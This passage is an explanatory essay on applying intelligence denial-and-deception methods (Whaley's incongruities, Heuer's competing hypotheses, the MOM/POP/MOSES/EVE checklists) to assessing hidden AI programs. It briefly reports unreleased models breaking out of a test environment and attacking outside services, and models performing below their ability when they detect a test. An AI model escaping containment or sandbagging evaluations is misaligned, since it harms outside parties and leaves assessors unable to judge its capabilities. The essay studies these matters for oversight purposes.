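# Denial and deception analysis applied to concealed national and corporate AI programs

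## What denial and deception are, and how they bear on judging AI programs

Denial and deception analysis is the branch of intelligence work in which analysts try to establish whether an opponent is hiding something or feeding them a false picture. For most of its history it dealt with military subjects. Bruce (2020), in *The Rise and Fall of an Intelligence Discipline*, traces the American effort back to a 1946 naval study of Soviet covert deception, and in 1983 President Reagan ordered the intelligence agencies to assign staff specifically to the problem. Artificial intelligence now poses a similar problem. The companies that build the most capable AI systems, and the governments that host or direct those companies, know far more about the systems than anyone outside, yet several outside bodies are responsible for judging what the systems can do and how dangerous they are.

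In April 2026 the Chinese AI company DeepSeek released V4 Pro, a model whose weights (the numbers that a model learns in training and that fix its behavior) anyone may download. DeepSeek published scores on benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks) that it had chosen itself, and on these V4 Pro roughly matched American models about two months old. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's AI testing body, then ran nine benchmarks that it had chosen before seeing any results, and estimated the lag at about eight months (CAISI, 2026). On a public set of graduate-level science questions, V4 Pro scored 90 percent and Opus 4.6, a model from the American company Anthropic, scored 91. On a software test that CAISI had built and kept private, V4 Pro scored 44 and Opus 4.6 scored 60.

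Neither figure settles whether DeepSeek meant to mislead anyone. DeepSeek acknowledged in its own paper that V4 trailed the best models by three to six months, as Chris McGuire pointed out in the Council on Foreign Relations' *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry* (2026), and CAISI belongs to a government that treats Chinese AI companies as rivals. McGuire also noted that the V4 paper, unlike the one for the earlier V3, doesn't mention the chips used for the model. In February, a senior US official had told Reuters that DeepSeek had trained its forthcoming model on Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which the United States bars from sale to China, and that Washington expected the company to remove the technical signs of it (*China's DeepSeek trained AI model on Nvidia's best chip despite US ban*, 2026). The official would not say how the government knew. CAISI could download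 and test the model, but the scores didn't show which chips DeepSeek had used.

### Denial, deception and their neighbors

*Strategic Denial and Deception* (Godson and Wirtz, 2000) defines denial as the attempt to block information from which an opponent could learn some truth, and deception as the effort to make the opponent believe something untrue. Denial can be as simple as encrypting messages or splitting a secret among people who each know a part. A 2006 internal article from the US National Security Agency, in The Intercept's *Snowden Archive*, lists such methods and attributes the surprise of India's nuclear tests in May 1998 to foreign denial and deception. Deception needs a channel, meaning any route by which information reaches the observer, such as a satellite image, a trade record, a company's paper or an informant.

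Denial and deception usually go together, because a false story lasts only while the truth stays hidden. In the late 1920s, when a treaty barred Germany from having an air force, it ran "Advertising Squadrons" that offered skywriting and served as the first operational units of a new air force. The Soviet Union disguised deep underground command posts near Moscow as research sites. According to Bruce, American analysts exposed them in the early 1980s only by comparing ten years of overhead images and looking for anomalous changes.

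Bruce's definition of deception also covers "true but tailored information", so a company can deceive while publishing only accurate numbers about its AI, if it picks them so that readers will draw a false conclusion. *Multidisciplinary Perspectives on Military Deception* (Daniel, Herbig and colleagues, 1980) adds a purpose to the definition, which is to shape a belief and, through it, an action that gives the deceiver an advantage. It also separates deceptions that mislead from those that merely confuse. Before the Normandy landings of 1944, the Allies misled the Germans into expecting a larger invasion at Calais, and also threatened Scandinavia, Italy and southern France, which kept German forces spread out. The owner of an AI program may likewise gain enough by keeping assessors undecided.

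Commercial secrecy looks much like denial from outside. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, accept that companies sometimes have to limit disclosure to protect trade secrets, but warn that this makes independent study harder. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) describes another motive: a developer may hold back details so that criminals cannot use them to break a model's safeguards. Both kinds of secrecy keep true information from assessors, but they are aimed at competitors or criminals. One rough test is whether the owner would show the material to an assessor bound to confidentiality. Silence alone is weak evidence, since the missing line about chips in the V4 paper could reflect either a smuggling operation or a company's decision to tell its rivals less.

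False beliefs about an AI program can come from honest error rather than deception. CAISI notes that its own scores on SWE-Bench Verified, a coding benchmark, tend to be lower than other testers' scores, probably because of differences in prompts, supporting software and computing budgets. Test questions may also have appeared in a model's training data, which inflates its score whether or not the developer knows.

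Selective disclosure comes closest to deception. DeepSeek reported benchmarks that made its model look good, and CAISI reproduced one of the company's results. Selective disclosure becomes deception when the discloser intends the audience to believe something false. Outsiders can rarely observe that intention, so the same published numbers may support a charge of either deception or ordinary salesmanship.

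### Hiding, exaggerating and playing down

The owner of an AI program can distort an outsider's picture of it in three directions.

Denial hides all or part of a program from view. Unproven allegations about DeepSeek's chips are an example. Bloomberg, in *DeepSeek Has Used Banned Nvidia Chips, The Information Says* (2025), relayed a report that the chips were first sent to data centers in countries where their sale was legal, passed inspection there by server equipment makers, and were then shipped to China in pieces. The sources were unnamed, and Nvidia disputed the story (Tom's Hardware, *Nvidia decries 'far-fetched' reports of smuggling in face of DeepSeek training reports*). If the story is true, the scheme combined denial with deception, because by the same account some of the data centers were fake.

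Exaggeration makes a program look stronger than it is. DeepSeek's choice of benchmarks had this effect, whether or not the company intended it. A reader who saw only DeepSeek's scores would have placed V4 Pro about six months closer to the American frontier than CAISI did.

Playing down makes a program look weaker or safer than it is. A company could have a model in internal use that is far more capable than anything it sells, give a government institute only the released model to test, and let the results be taken as a measure of everything it has. Every score would be accurate, but together they would understate the company's capability. A model may also perform below its ability when it detects a test, in which case the developer may be as badly informed as the assessor. Bengio and colleagues report that models now more often distinguish tests from real use, so dangerous capabilities could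 go undetected before release.

### How developers build a frontier model

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its day. Building one takes chips, data centers, algorithms, data and people, and an outsider has to estimate a program from these inputs.

The chips are specialized processors, mostly graphics processing units (GPUs), that do huge numbers of simple calculations at once. Analysts call this computing power compute and often measure it in H100-equivalents, each equal to the power of one Nvidia H100 chip. In pre-training, the first stage of training, the model processes a very large amount of text, images or sound and adjusts its weights to represent the patterns in it. Bengio and colleagues say this takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of chips. The chips sit in data centers, which supply electricity and cooling and which the developer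 may own or rent.

Algorithms are the model designs and training methods that turn compute into ability. They exist as code and as researchers' know-how. Data comes largely from the internet, and staff and contractors clean and filter it. A second stage, post-training, then refines the model with human feedback or with tasks whose answers a program can check, such as mathematics and code. Post-training uses less compute and much more labor than the first stage. Developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars.

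Two recent changes make it harder for outsiders to estimate a model's capabilities from its training compute. Bengio and colleagues find that progress comes increasingly from post-training and from giving models more computing time when they answer, so an observer who knew only the size of the pre-training run would tend to underrate newer models. The second change is distillation, in which developers train a model on the outputs of a stronger one. Distillation is cheap, but it cannot by itself produce a model stronger than the best existing one, which it needs as a teacher. It also leaves evidence with the teacher model's owner. According to Michael Horowitz, writing for the Council on Foreign Relations, American companies allege that DeepSeek used fake accounts to collect answers from Anthropic's models and improve its own systems with them.

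### What an owner can conceal

The things worth concealing differ greatly in the evidence that they leave outside the program.

| What the owner may conceal | Example | Evidence outside the program |
|---|---|---|
| Existence | A secret project, or an unreleased model | Buildings, power use and hiring if the project is large; almost none for one more model on chips already in use |
| Compute | Number, type and origin of chips | Data centers, electricity demand, cooling equipment, sales and shipping records |
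| Algorithms | A more efficient training method | No physical trace; papers, patents and staff who change jobs |
| Capability | Skill at finding software flaws | None until someone tests or uses the model |
| Safety incidents | A model that escapes its test environment | Internal logs, unless the incident reaches someone else's systems |
| Intentions | Plans for military use, or for a sudden release | No physical trace; orders, budgets, private messages |

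Compute is therefore the most exposed item, and a program's existence is exposed only to the extent that it depends on compute. A covert program that shares a data center with ordinary commercial work could go unnoticed even if every satellite operator knew about the building.

According to *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026), regulators cannot determine independently which internal systems a company has, what they can do or how staff use them. A legal power to demand code and weights does not help much, because an official must first know whom to ask. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, lists what companies disclose voluntarily or not at all, including the gap between their internal and public models and how they divide compute among tasks. To illustrate weak disclosure rules, it cites a July 2026 incident in which unreleased OpenAI models broke out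 of a closed test environment and attacked outside services, including the AI platform Hugging Face. IFP notes that neither California's nor New York's AI safety law would have required OpenAI to disclose the incident. An attack like this leaves evidence with its victims, but a similar failure that stayed inside the company's own network would leave no evidence outside the company.

### Assessors and their two kinds of mistake

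An assessor is a body that judges AI capabilities and risks from outside the program. National AI security institutes, such as CAISI and Britain's AI Security Institute, are government bodies that test models. International scientific panels, such as the group behind the International AI Safety Report and the United Nations' Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, gather and weigh evidence for governments. Independent evaluators, such as METR and Apollo Research, test models for particular dangers. Regulators use legal powers to demand documents. Intelligence agencies collect information without the owner's consent, partly through national technical means, which are a state's own satellites and signals interception.

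Except for the intelligence agencies, these bodies depend heavily on the people they judge. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) points out that outside evaluators need access to the models and the developers' permission, and that some companies threaten in their terms of service to ban researchers who expose flaws.

Any assessor can err in two ways. A miss fails to find a deception that exists; a false alarm finds one that does not. McClelland (2011), in *Use of Signal Detection Theory as a Tool for Enhancing Performance*, explains why reducing one tends to increase the other. Evidence comes in degrees, and the analyst must decide how much of it justifies an alert. Moving that threshold changes the mix of errors and adds no skill. Skill is a separate quantity,

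d′ = z(H) − z(F),

where H is the share of real cases that the analyst catches, F is the share of innocent cases that the analyst flags, and z converts each share into a position on the normal curve. An agency that catches 80 percent of deceptions and accuses 20 percent of honest programs has a d′ of about 1.7. If it demands stronger evidence until it accuses only 5 percent of honest programs, and its skill stays the same, it will catch about 52 percent of deceptions. Only better evidence or better methods improve both numbers at once.

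McClelland suspects that a notorious miss makes agencies more prone to false alarms, and vice versa, and notes that American intelligence agencies missed the attacks of September 2001 and soon afterwards wrongly concluded that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction. With AI, a miss could leave other governments unprepared for a dangerous system. A false alarm could lead an honest developer to stop cooperating with an assessor, or give a rival state a reason to speed up its own program.

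### Three positions

One group would use deception analysis to address the problem. Barton Whaley, an American scholar of military deception, held that a false story always leaves mismatches with the facts. Richards Heuer and Randolph Pherson, both veterans of US intelligence, gave analysts checklists that prompt them to look for these mismatches. Bruce, who did deception analysis at the CIA, argues that the United States still needs it.

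A second group distrusts the search for deception, because an analyst who expects deception can read almost any evidence as a sign of it. Its usual example is James Angleton, the CIA's counterintelligence chief until 1974. According to Bruce, Angleton's exaggerated view of Soviet deception left his colleagues hostile to the subject for years.

The third position is that assessors should rely on inspection and verification, through site visits, agreed access and devices that measure what chips are doing, so that their judgments depend less on guesses about motive. IFP wants CAISI and industry to jointly lead a consortium that would coordinate the construction of a fully verifiable data center. It also wants more spying on Chinese AI companies, so one set of proposals can draw on more than one position.

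The disagreement is partly about facts. If large data centers cannot be hidden, suspicion adds little to judgments about compute, and the dispute moves to algorithms and capability, where inspectors may have nothing to inspect. It also matters whether owners have more reason to hide, exaggerate or play down their programs, since a checklist written for one of these may miss the others. Past cases in which AI companies withheld or overstated something are evidence about whether analysts, leakers or inspectors are most likely to uncover the truth. An international panel needs the goodwill of the states it reports on, so it has to decide how much it can say when it has only a suspicion.

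## The case for deception analysis in the work of Whaley and Heuer

The case for looking for deception begins with evidence that secrecy alone rarely produces surprise. *Stratagem* (Whaley, 1969) examined how attackers achieved surprise in the wars of the twentieth century. Warnings almost always reached the victim, because a large operation involves many people and visible movements, and the warnings became more specific as preparations advanced. Whaley could attribute at most 4 of 61 strategic surprises between 1914 and 1968, and at most 7 of 54 tactical surprises, mainly to the attacker's security. Attackers who could not hide their preparations therefore had to make the enemy misinterpret them.

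If a large secret usually needs a false story to protect it, an analyst can look for the mismatches that Whaley expected every false story to leave. Heuer, who spent 24 years as a CIA operations officer before he turned to methods of analysis, explained why analysts tend to overlook these mismatches and proposed procedures to correct for this. Whaley documented many successful deceptions, but he had much less evidence about detecting a deception while it was under way.

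### Hiding the real and showing the false

In 1982 Whaley published a theory meant to cover deception in every field. According to the National Research Council's *A Broader Concept of Deception* (1991), he built it from cases in war and stage magic and drew on diplomats, counterespionage officers, con artists, poker players and football quarterbacks, among others. He divided every deception into hiding something real and showing something false, with three forms of each.

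A deceiver can hide a thing by masking, repackaging or dazzling. Masking keeps it out of sight or makes it blend into its surroundings. In 1962 the Soviet Union sent missiles to Cuba below deck on ships. *Deception*, a 1972 talk by the American warning analysts Davis and Grabo, found that not one specific leak had revealed the cargo. Repackaging makes the real thing look like something else. In 1941 Germany explained its build-up on the Soviet border as an exercise connected with the planned invasion of Britain. Dazzling confuses the observer about the features that matter, so it suits a thing that the observer will see anyway. In the First World War, the British navy painted ships in jagged patterns so that submarine captains would misjudge their course and speed.

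The showing part of a deception can mimic, invent or decoy. Mimicking copies something that exists. Winston Churchill had a dummy fleet built in 1914 in the hope of luring the German High Seas Fleet into battle. Inventing creates something with no original. In 1943 British intelligence gave a corpse the identity of an officer who had never lived, planted false invasion papers on it and let it drift ashore in Spain. Decoying draws attention to the wrong place. In October 1952 American forces staged a mock landing near Kojo, on the North Korean coast, to pull enemy troops toward the sea.

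Any of the hiding forms can combine with any of the showing forms, which gives nine types of deception. Whaley ranked masking as the most effective form and decoying as the least. He also found that every trick in an exhaustive list of magic tricks fit one of the nine types. The National Research Council called this the only test anyone had made of such a classification, and noted that nobody yet knew whether independent judges would sort the tricks the same way. Pairing hiding with showing is still useful to an analyst, who can ask what a suspicious display covers and what the owner of a suspected secret shows in its place.

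### Why imitations leave incongruities

Whaley and Jeffrey Busby extended the theory to detection in a chapter of a 2002 volume edited by Godson and Wirtz. Reid and Black summarize the detection rules in *Toward a holistic model of deception*. The central rule concerns incongruities, which are mismatches between what an observer sees and what the observer would see if the story were true. A false thing conflicts with at least one of its own characteristics, which a real thing never does.

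Whaley and Busby's plus-minus rule holds that a false object must have something extra or lack something compared with the real one, because a copy that matched in every respect would be the real thing. An inflatable tank, for example, has a tank's outline from the air, but it weighs too little to leave deep tracks, gives off no engine heat and receives no fuel. The deceiver can fix any of these faults, perhaps by dragging a roller across the field to make tracks, but each fix takes effort and may add a new oddity, such as tracks that lead nowhere. The rule also applies to a disguised activity, because the real work continues and keeps producing effects that the cover story does not explain.

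To find the mismatch, an analyst can compare the story with the facts under nine headings: pattern, players, intention, payoff, place, time, strength, style and channel. A Soviet analyst checking the German story by place in 1941 would have asked why troops meant to invade Britain were gathering on the far side of German-held Europe from the Channel. Whaley and Busby also separated passive detection, which works with the evidence at hand, from active detection, which looks for new evidence where the story predicts it should exist. Another of their techniques, pre-detection, is to study an opponent's goals, abilities and habits before any particular deception begins.

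The argument is hard to fault logically, but it guarantees only that a mismatch exists, not that an observer can see it. The missiles below deck were inconsistent with the Soviet account of the shipments, but no American could look into the holds. A harder problem is that analysts compare what they see with their own idea of the real thing, which may be wrong, so an honest program can look incongruous to someone who misunderstands how such programs work.

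Analysts therefore need to judge how strongly an incongruity suggests deception, as well as identify it. The usual measure is the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the observation if there is deception divided by its probability if there is none. Tracks that lead nowhere are common around dummy tanks and rare around working ones, so their ratio is high. Missing paperwork is nearly as common in honest offices as in dishonest ones, so its ratio is close to one and it should barely change an analyst's estimate.

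### Whaley's 168 battles

Whaley's collection grew out of an attempt to support a more pessimistic theory. In a 1962 study of Pearl Harbor, the American historian Roberta Wohlstetter argued that true warnings, or signals, reach the victim mixed with irrelevant reports, or noise, and can be told apart only in hindsight. Whaley tried to reproduce her result with Germany's 1941 attack on the Soviet Union, but concluded that German deception explained Stalin's surprise better. He then assembled the larger collection to learn which explanation fitted more often, and found that deception did. The difference matters in practice because false signals, unlike noise, are planted for a purpose that an analyst can try to infer.

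The collection covers 168 battles in 16 wars from 1914 to 1968. It includes 68 cases of strategic surprise or strategic deception, which Whaley believed were all or nearly all that occurred in these wars. He added 47 selected tactical cases and 53 battles for which he had no specific evidence of surprise or deception. In a different set of 53 cases, he found that deception had directly helped the attacker achieve strategic surprise in 41. By 1979 he had drafted an enlarged database of 232 battles in 20 wars.

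Whaley also found that attackers did better with surprise, and the introduction to the talk by Davis and Grabo gives some of his results. Of 50 battles in which the attacker achieved intense surprise, 1 ended in the attacker's defeat, and in 17 the attacker far exceeded its objectives. Of 50 battles without initial surprise, 30 ended in the attacker's defeat, and in 1 the results substantially exceeded expectations. Average casualties favored the attacker by 15 to 1 with surprise and by 1.7 to 1 without it. If deception brings surprise and surprise brings results like these, a competent opponent has good reason to attempt deception, and analysts should expect it.

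Whaley warned against treating these numbers as statistics about war in general. His tactical and contrast cases were not random samples, and he urged great caution in applying the percentages outside the period he studied. His method may also have strengthened the apparent link between deception and surprise. About halfway through the research, he began looking closely for deception whenever a source reported surprise, so he probably searched those cases harder than the others. Commanders who planned deceptions may also have been better in other ways, which alone would have improved their results.

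The collection measures how often deceivers succeeded, and each success was also a failure by the victim's analysts. Whaley's evidence that deception can be detected comes instead from how he found the cases. Only six had come to his attention already labeled as deception. He uncovered the rest from public sources, without using his top-secret clearance, by following clues such as lopsided casualties or results that far exceeded expectations. He insisted that this was not hindsight, because he had started each case knowing only that someone had been surprised. But casualty figures exist only after a battle, so some of his clues would not have helped the victim. In his introduction to the 2007 reprint of *Stratagem*, he named testing detection techniques against the database as perhaps the most important research that remained.

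### Confusing an observer and convincing one

Donald Daniel and Katherine Herbig distinguish deceptions that confuse from deceptions that mislead. The two kinds leave different mismatches for an analyst to find. The confusing kind surrounds the truth with plausible alternatives. Before the invasion of Sicily in 1943, for example, the British threatened several other targets in the Mediterranean and simulated two postponements of invasions they never intended to carry out. Later German testimony suggests that the defenders were confused about both the place and the date.

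Whaley used simple arithmetic to explain this kind of deception. A victim who sees one possible target will guard the right one. With two equally likely targets, the victim has a one-in-two chance of guessing correctly, and with three the chance is one in three. The attacker gains most by adding the second possible target, which ends the victim's certainty. The deception works if the victim waits for more information or spreads forces too thinly, even if no one believes a falsehood for long.

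Misleading deception reduces ambiguity by making one wrong answer attractive. Stalin expected Germany to issue an ultimatum before any attack, and the German deception in 1941 built on that expectation. In Whaley's words, the ruse made Stalin "quite certain, very decisive, and wrong." A misleading deception can benefit the deceiver more than a confusing one, but it is harder to achieve because prudent commanders keep some forces ready for other possibilities. Daniel and Herbig therefore placed deceptions on a scale between full conviction and full confusion, with the Calais deception of 1944 about three-quarters of the way toward conviction. When a target resists the false answer, a misleading deception often becomes a confusing one, which may still help the deceiver.

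An analyst who suspects a misleading deception can take the favored story and look for facts that don't fit it. This fails against deliberate confusion, because there is no single story to refute. Daniel and Herbig suggest looking instead for uncertainty that persists when it should be shrinking. Analysts normally expect an opponent's preparations to make the goal clearer as the date approaches, and a deceiver who wants ambiguity has to prevent this. Persistent uncertainty is a kind of incongruity, but a weak one, because an opponent who has not yet decided produces the same effect.

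### Why several independent channels are hard to control

In their "law of multiple sensors," Whaley and Busby advise analysts to examine a story through more than one channel. A deceiver has to know which channels the observer uses, put matching false signals into each, suppress the true signals and keep the timing consistent. If the deceiver has an independent 80 percent chance of controlling each channel, the chance of controlling two is 64 percent, and the chance of controlling five is about 33 percent. With enough channels, even a skilled deceiver will probably leave a true signal in at least one.

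The calculation depends on the channels being independent, so their agreement is reassuring only if the suspected deceiver could not have reached them all. For the Calais deception, the Allies simulated troop concentrations in southeast England, fed reports through agents, spread rumors and arranged their bombing to suit the story. A German analyst who counted four agreeing channels would have felt well informed, but the Allies controlled them all, including German agents in Britain who were secretly working for the British. Strong German forces stayed near Calais for six weeks after the Normandy landings. Whaley measured the sophistication of a deception by counting the types of channel the deceiver used. He called the count crude but surprisingly effective, and he found that greater effort in a deception plan went with greater surprise.

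Feedback makes the deceiver's task easier. The National Research Council describes a scheme that the journalist Edward Epstein attributed to James Angleton of the CIA. A false informant feeds disinformation to the victim, and a second agent inside the victim's organization reports how the victim interprets it. The deceiver can then adjust the story to fit what the victim believes and repair incongruities as the victim notices them. Whaley's argument that incongruities always exist still holds, but the observer's best clues may disappear soon after anyone mentions them. An organization that keeps its doubts confidential denies the deceiver this feedback.

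### Heuer on why existing beliefs help the deceiver

Heuer published his main argument about deception in 1981, after presenting an earlier version in the study by Daniel and colleagues. He started from psychological research on perception, which showed that people interpret new information through their existing beliefs and fit most of it to those beliefs without noticing. A deceiver can therefore reinforce an existing belief with only modest evidence, and the victim will explain away much of what contradicts that belief. Changing a belief is harder because the deceiver has to overcome the same tendency.

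In Heuer's account, knowing that someone may be lying gives little protection, because even suspicious people keep favoring their first hypothesis. They trust consistent evidence over complete evidence and rely on familiar comparisons whether or not those are the most accurate. Douglas MacEachin, a former head of analysis at the CIA, wrote in the foreword to Heuer (1999), *Psychology of Intelligence Analysis*, that experts make the same mistakes and that their confidence can make the effects worse.

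The Soviet invasion of Czechoslovakia in 1968 shows how a record of honest statements can make a later deception easier to believe. For years the Soviet Union had announced its major military exercises in Eastern Europe, and according to Davis and Grabo the announcements had always been accurate. That summer Moscow used announced exercises as cover for deploying the invasion force, and many American analysts reported the exercises as real. Some still did so in reviews written after the invasion. Davis and Grabo called the Soviet deception elementary, so its success must have depended largely on the analysts' expectations.

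Theodore Sarbin, a psychologist who contributed to the same study as Heuer, argued instead that each strategic deception is a unique event, so frequencies from past cases cannot predict the next one. He wanted people with a gift for empathy to judge whether the available information formed a coherent and credible plot. His objection is a fair reason not to use Whaley's percentages as odds in a new case. But a competent deceiver supplies a coherent plot, and Heuer found that people overvalue consistency, which suggests that such a deceiver could fool Sarbin's judges.

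Heuer's own remedy was a procedure he called analysis of competing hypotheses. It came partly from the case of Yuri Nosenko, a KGB officer who defected to the United States in 1964 and whom some CIA officers believed the KGB had sent. James Bruce describes the episode in his obituary of Heuer, the CIA's *Richards J. Heuer Jr. (1927–2018)* (2018). Heuer first found the long case against Nosenko persuasive, then found the case for him more so. He concluded that each side had picked evidence like a lawyer. Under his procedure, analysts list all the plausible hypotheses, compare every piece of evidence with each one, and try to reject hypotheses rather than confirm one. They favor the hypothesis with the least evidence against it, check how far the result depends on a few critical items, and write down what future observations would change their minds.

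Bruce reports that a former student of a CIA course on deception applied the procedure to Libya shortly after the course's first session. Heuer had helped develop and teach the course, which followed a 1984 conference. American analysts had believed that an accidental fire at the Rabta chemical weapons plant had cost Libya part of its weapons capability. The student showed that Libya had faked this, using false evidence that reached several kinds of intelligence at once. The case is good evidence that structured analysis can expose an ongoing deception across multiple channels. But it is a single case told by a founder of the course, with no count of how often the same training produced nothing or pointed to a deception that did not exist.

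### When an analyst may drop the deception hypothesis

Analysts consider most explanations because some evidence suggests them, but Heuer made an exception for deception. In *Improving Intelligence Analysis*, the closing chapter of his 1999 book, he told analysts to keep a reasonable deception hypothesis on the list even if nothing supports it yet, since a government that conceals its intentions well will leave little for a casual observer to see. McPherson (2010), in *Deception Recognition*, quotes Heuer's condition for rejecting the hypothesis, which is that someone has disproved the deception or at least searched systematically for evidence of it and found none.

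A small calculation shows why the quality of the search matters. Bayes' rule, the standard rule for updating a probability on new evidence, multiplies the odds of a hypothesis by the likelihood ratio of the evidence:

odds after the evidence = odds before × likelihood ratio

Suppose an analyst thinks there is a 25 percent chance, or odds of 1 to 3, that a government is secretly preparing a weapons test. Satellite pictures then show nothing unusual. For illustration, suppose a government with nothing to hide would produce such pictures 95 percent of the time, and one hiding its preparations skillfully would produce them 70 percent of the time. The likelihood ratio is 0.70 / 0.95, or about 0.74, so the probability of secret preparations falls only to about 20 percent. If a more thorough search that would catch hidden preparations 80 percent of the time had found nothing, the ratio would be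 0.20 / 0.95, or about 0.21, and the probability would fall from 25 percent to under 7 percent.

Heuer's rule is therefore a reasonable guard against dismissing deception too early, but it justifies permanent suspicion if nobody says in advance what a sufficient search would be. A flexible enough deception hypothesis can fit almost any observation, which gives it an advantage under a procedure that favors the hypothesis with the least evidence against it. The analyst can reduce this advantage by stating the suspected deception precisely, including who is hiding what and through which channels, so that some findings would count against it.

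### The four checklists

The four deception checklists known as MOM, POP, MOSES and EVE appear to come from Pherson, though writers often credit Heuer. *Deception Detection*, a blog post by The Mind Collection, attributes them to Pherson's *Handbook of Analytic Tools & Techniques*. An edition of the handbook appeared in 2008, two years before Heuer and Pherson's joint textbook, *Structured Analytic Techniques for Intelligence Analysis*. The textbook also contains the lists, which probably explains the confusion. Heuer did contribute to their content, since his 1999 chapter already advised analysts to weigh an opponent's motives, opportunities and means for deception, but the chapter does not use the acronyms.

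Pherson intended analysts to go through the full set of lists only when an initial check gave cause for concern. Analysts first consider whether the suspected party has a history of deception, whether the timing is odd or the stakes high, whether a major decision depends on a single piece of information, and whether the other side could learn if a deception had worked.

| Checklist | Question for the analyst | Answer that raises suspicion |
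|---|---|---|
| MOM: motive, opportunity, means | What would the other side gain if the observer believed this? | A definite advantage |
| | Through which channels could it reach the observer? | At least one that the observer relies on |
| | Does it have the skill and equipment to create the false picture? | Yes |
| | What would it suffer if someone exposed the deception? | Little, compared with the gain |
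| | Would it have to give away valuable true information to be believed? | No, or it can afford to |
| | Can it find out how the observer is reacting? | Yes |
| POP: past opposition practices | Has it deceived before? | Yes |
| | Does the present situation fit the earlier pattern? | Yes |
| | Do other historical precedents suggest deception? | Yes |
| | Have circumstances changed in a way that would explain deception now? | Yes |
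| MOSES: manipulability of sources | What is the source's record of accuracy? | Poor or unknown |
| | On what basis does the observer consider the source reliable? | Reputation alone |
| | Does the source have direct access to the facts? | No |
| | Could the suspected deceiver control or manipulate the source? | Yes |
| EVE: evaluation of evidence | Is the report accurate at every step from collection to delivery? | Nobody has checked |
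| | Does the critical evidence hold up? | No, or nobody can confirm it |
| | Does it conflict with evidence from other sources? | Yes |
| | Do other sources corroborate it? | No |
| | Is something missing that the observer would expect to see? | Yes |

The MOM and POP questions concern the possible deceiver. An analyst can answer most of them before seeing any suspicious evidence, so they help set the starting odds of deception. The MOSES and EVE questions concern the evidence and apply Whaley's ideas most directly, since they cover mismatches between channels and things that are absent when they should be present. A high score on MOM and POP with nothing under EVE means that deception would make sense for the other side, but not that it is taking place.

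Several answers are less straightforward than the table implies. A good record under POP should lower suspicion, but it can also help a deceiver. The Soviet Union's accurate exercise announcements made its cover story credible in 1968. Davis and Grabo observed that a state has to establish some credibility before it can deceive, so it cannot lie constantly. Corroboration under EVE also misleads if the deceiver has influenced the corroborating source, so the analyst needs the MOSES answers before giving agreement much weight. Experimenters have since tested whether such checklists improve judgment, and their results are part of the case against them.

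### The checklists applied to India's 1998 nuclear tests

On May 11 and 13, 1998, India exploded five nuclear devices at Pokhran, in the Rajasthan desert. American intelligence agencies gave no warning. At the request of the CIA's director, David Jeremiah, a retired admiral, led a review and summarized its findings in public that June. The case suits the checklists well because India and its observers had already learned something about each other's intentions. In 1995 American satellites had photographed preparations at the same site. The US ambassador showed the evidence to Indian officials, and India did not test.

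| Checklist | What analysts could have known before May 11, 1998 | What became clear only afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| MOM: motive | The Hindu nationalist party that took office in March had made a campaign promise to test | The new prime minister ordered the tests within weeks of taking office |
| MOM: opportunity and means | India had a test site, and its officials had seen in 1995 what American satellites could detect | Crews did much of the work at night, and scientists visited in army uniform |
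| MOM: risk, cost and feedback | Early discovery would bring American pressure, as in 1995, and an American protest would tell India that it had failed | Very few Indian officials had known of the decision |
| POP | India had prepared its first test, in 1974, in secret | The retreat of 1995 had been a postponement |
| MOSES | Assurances that India would review its defense policy first came from the government under suspicion | Some officials who dealt with the Americans did not know the plan |
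| EVE | Quiet satellite pictures were weak evidence, because India knew how to produce them | Analysts could tell which signs at the site had been preparations |

An analyst who had used the checklists in April would have found a motive, the means to hide preparations and a relevant precedent. The reassuring evidence came through channels that India could influence. These findings would have been enough to keep the deception hypothesis under consideration, which is all that Heuer's rule requires. The checklists would not have supplied a date, or proof that anyone was digging at Pokhran.

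Most of these answers had also been true in 1996 and 1997, when India did not test. An analyst who raised an alarm whenever India had the means, a precedent and sources it could manipulate would have been wrong for two years. The motive was new in 1998, because the government had changed. The most informative piece of evidence was therefore a public campaign promise.

Jeremiah found that analysts had discounted the promise because of an "everybody-thinks-like-us mindset". They assumed that Indian leaders would weigh the drawbacks of a test as American leaders would. The internal National Security Agency article instead attributed the surprise to foreign denial and deception, but both explanations can be true. Indian concealment kept activity out of the pictures, and American assumptions led analysts to accept those pictures as sufficient. Jeremiah's finding also exposes a weakness in the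 checklists, which depend on the analyst's own judgment of motive. An analyst who thought that testing made no sense for India would have recorded a weak motive and looked no further. Jeremiah recommended systematically bringing in outside experts whenever a major political transition might change a country's policy.

In *Improving Intelligence Analysis*, Heuer noted that an analyst who puts the odds at three to one against an event still leaves a 25 percent chance that it will happen. If the event is a new Indian government keeping its promise to test nuclear weapons, he argued, 25 percent might be enough to put technical collection systems on greater alert. That response suits the kind of evidence that the checklists produce because it accuses nobody, wastes little effort if the suspicion is wrong, and improves the search that Heuer required before anyone drops the deception hypothesis.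 He also advised analysts to specify in advance which observations would signal a significant change in the probabilities. For Pokhran in April 1998, these observations could have included new digging, fresh cables or a sudden movement of scientists.

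## The case that looking for deception misleads analysts

Heuer's rule lets an analyst drop the deception hypothesis only if a search that would probably have found deception finds none. Critics doubt that suspicious people can follow the rule. They argue that once analysts believe an opponent is hiding something, they treat a lack of evidence as proof that the opponent is hiding it well. Such analysts also dismiss denials because a guilty party would deny too, and disclosures because a deceiver may reveal some truth to win trust, so nothing the opponent does can count in its favor.

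Critics usually cite James Angleton, but official documents show the reasoning step by step in two other episodes. In 1976 a panel of outside experts reviewed American estimates of Soviet military power, and in 2002 American intelligence agencies judged that Iraq was hiding weapons of mass destruction.

### Team B and the missing submarine detector

During the Cold War, the American intelligence agencies regularly issued a joint estimate of Soviet nuclear forces. In 1976 the director of central intelligence, acting for a presidential advisory board, set up an "experiment in competitive analysis" in which outsiders independently reviewed the data behind the estimate. The outside panel, led by the Harvard historian Richard Pipes, became known as Team B. According to its report, the CIA's *Soviet Strategic Objectives* (1976), the organizers deliberately chose people with a "more somber view"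 of the Soviet threat than the agencies held. They asked the panel whether a good case could be made that Soviet aims were more ambitious than the official estimates allowed. The members had at most twelve weeks, and they conceded that the result had flaws.

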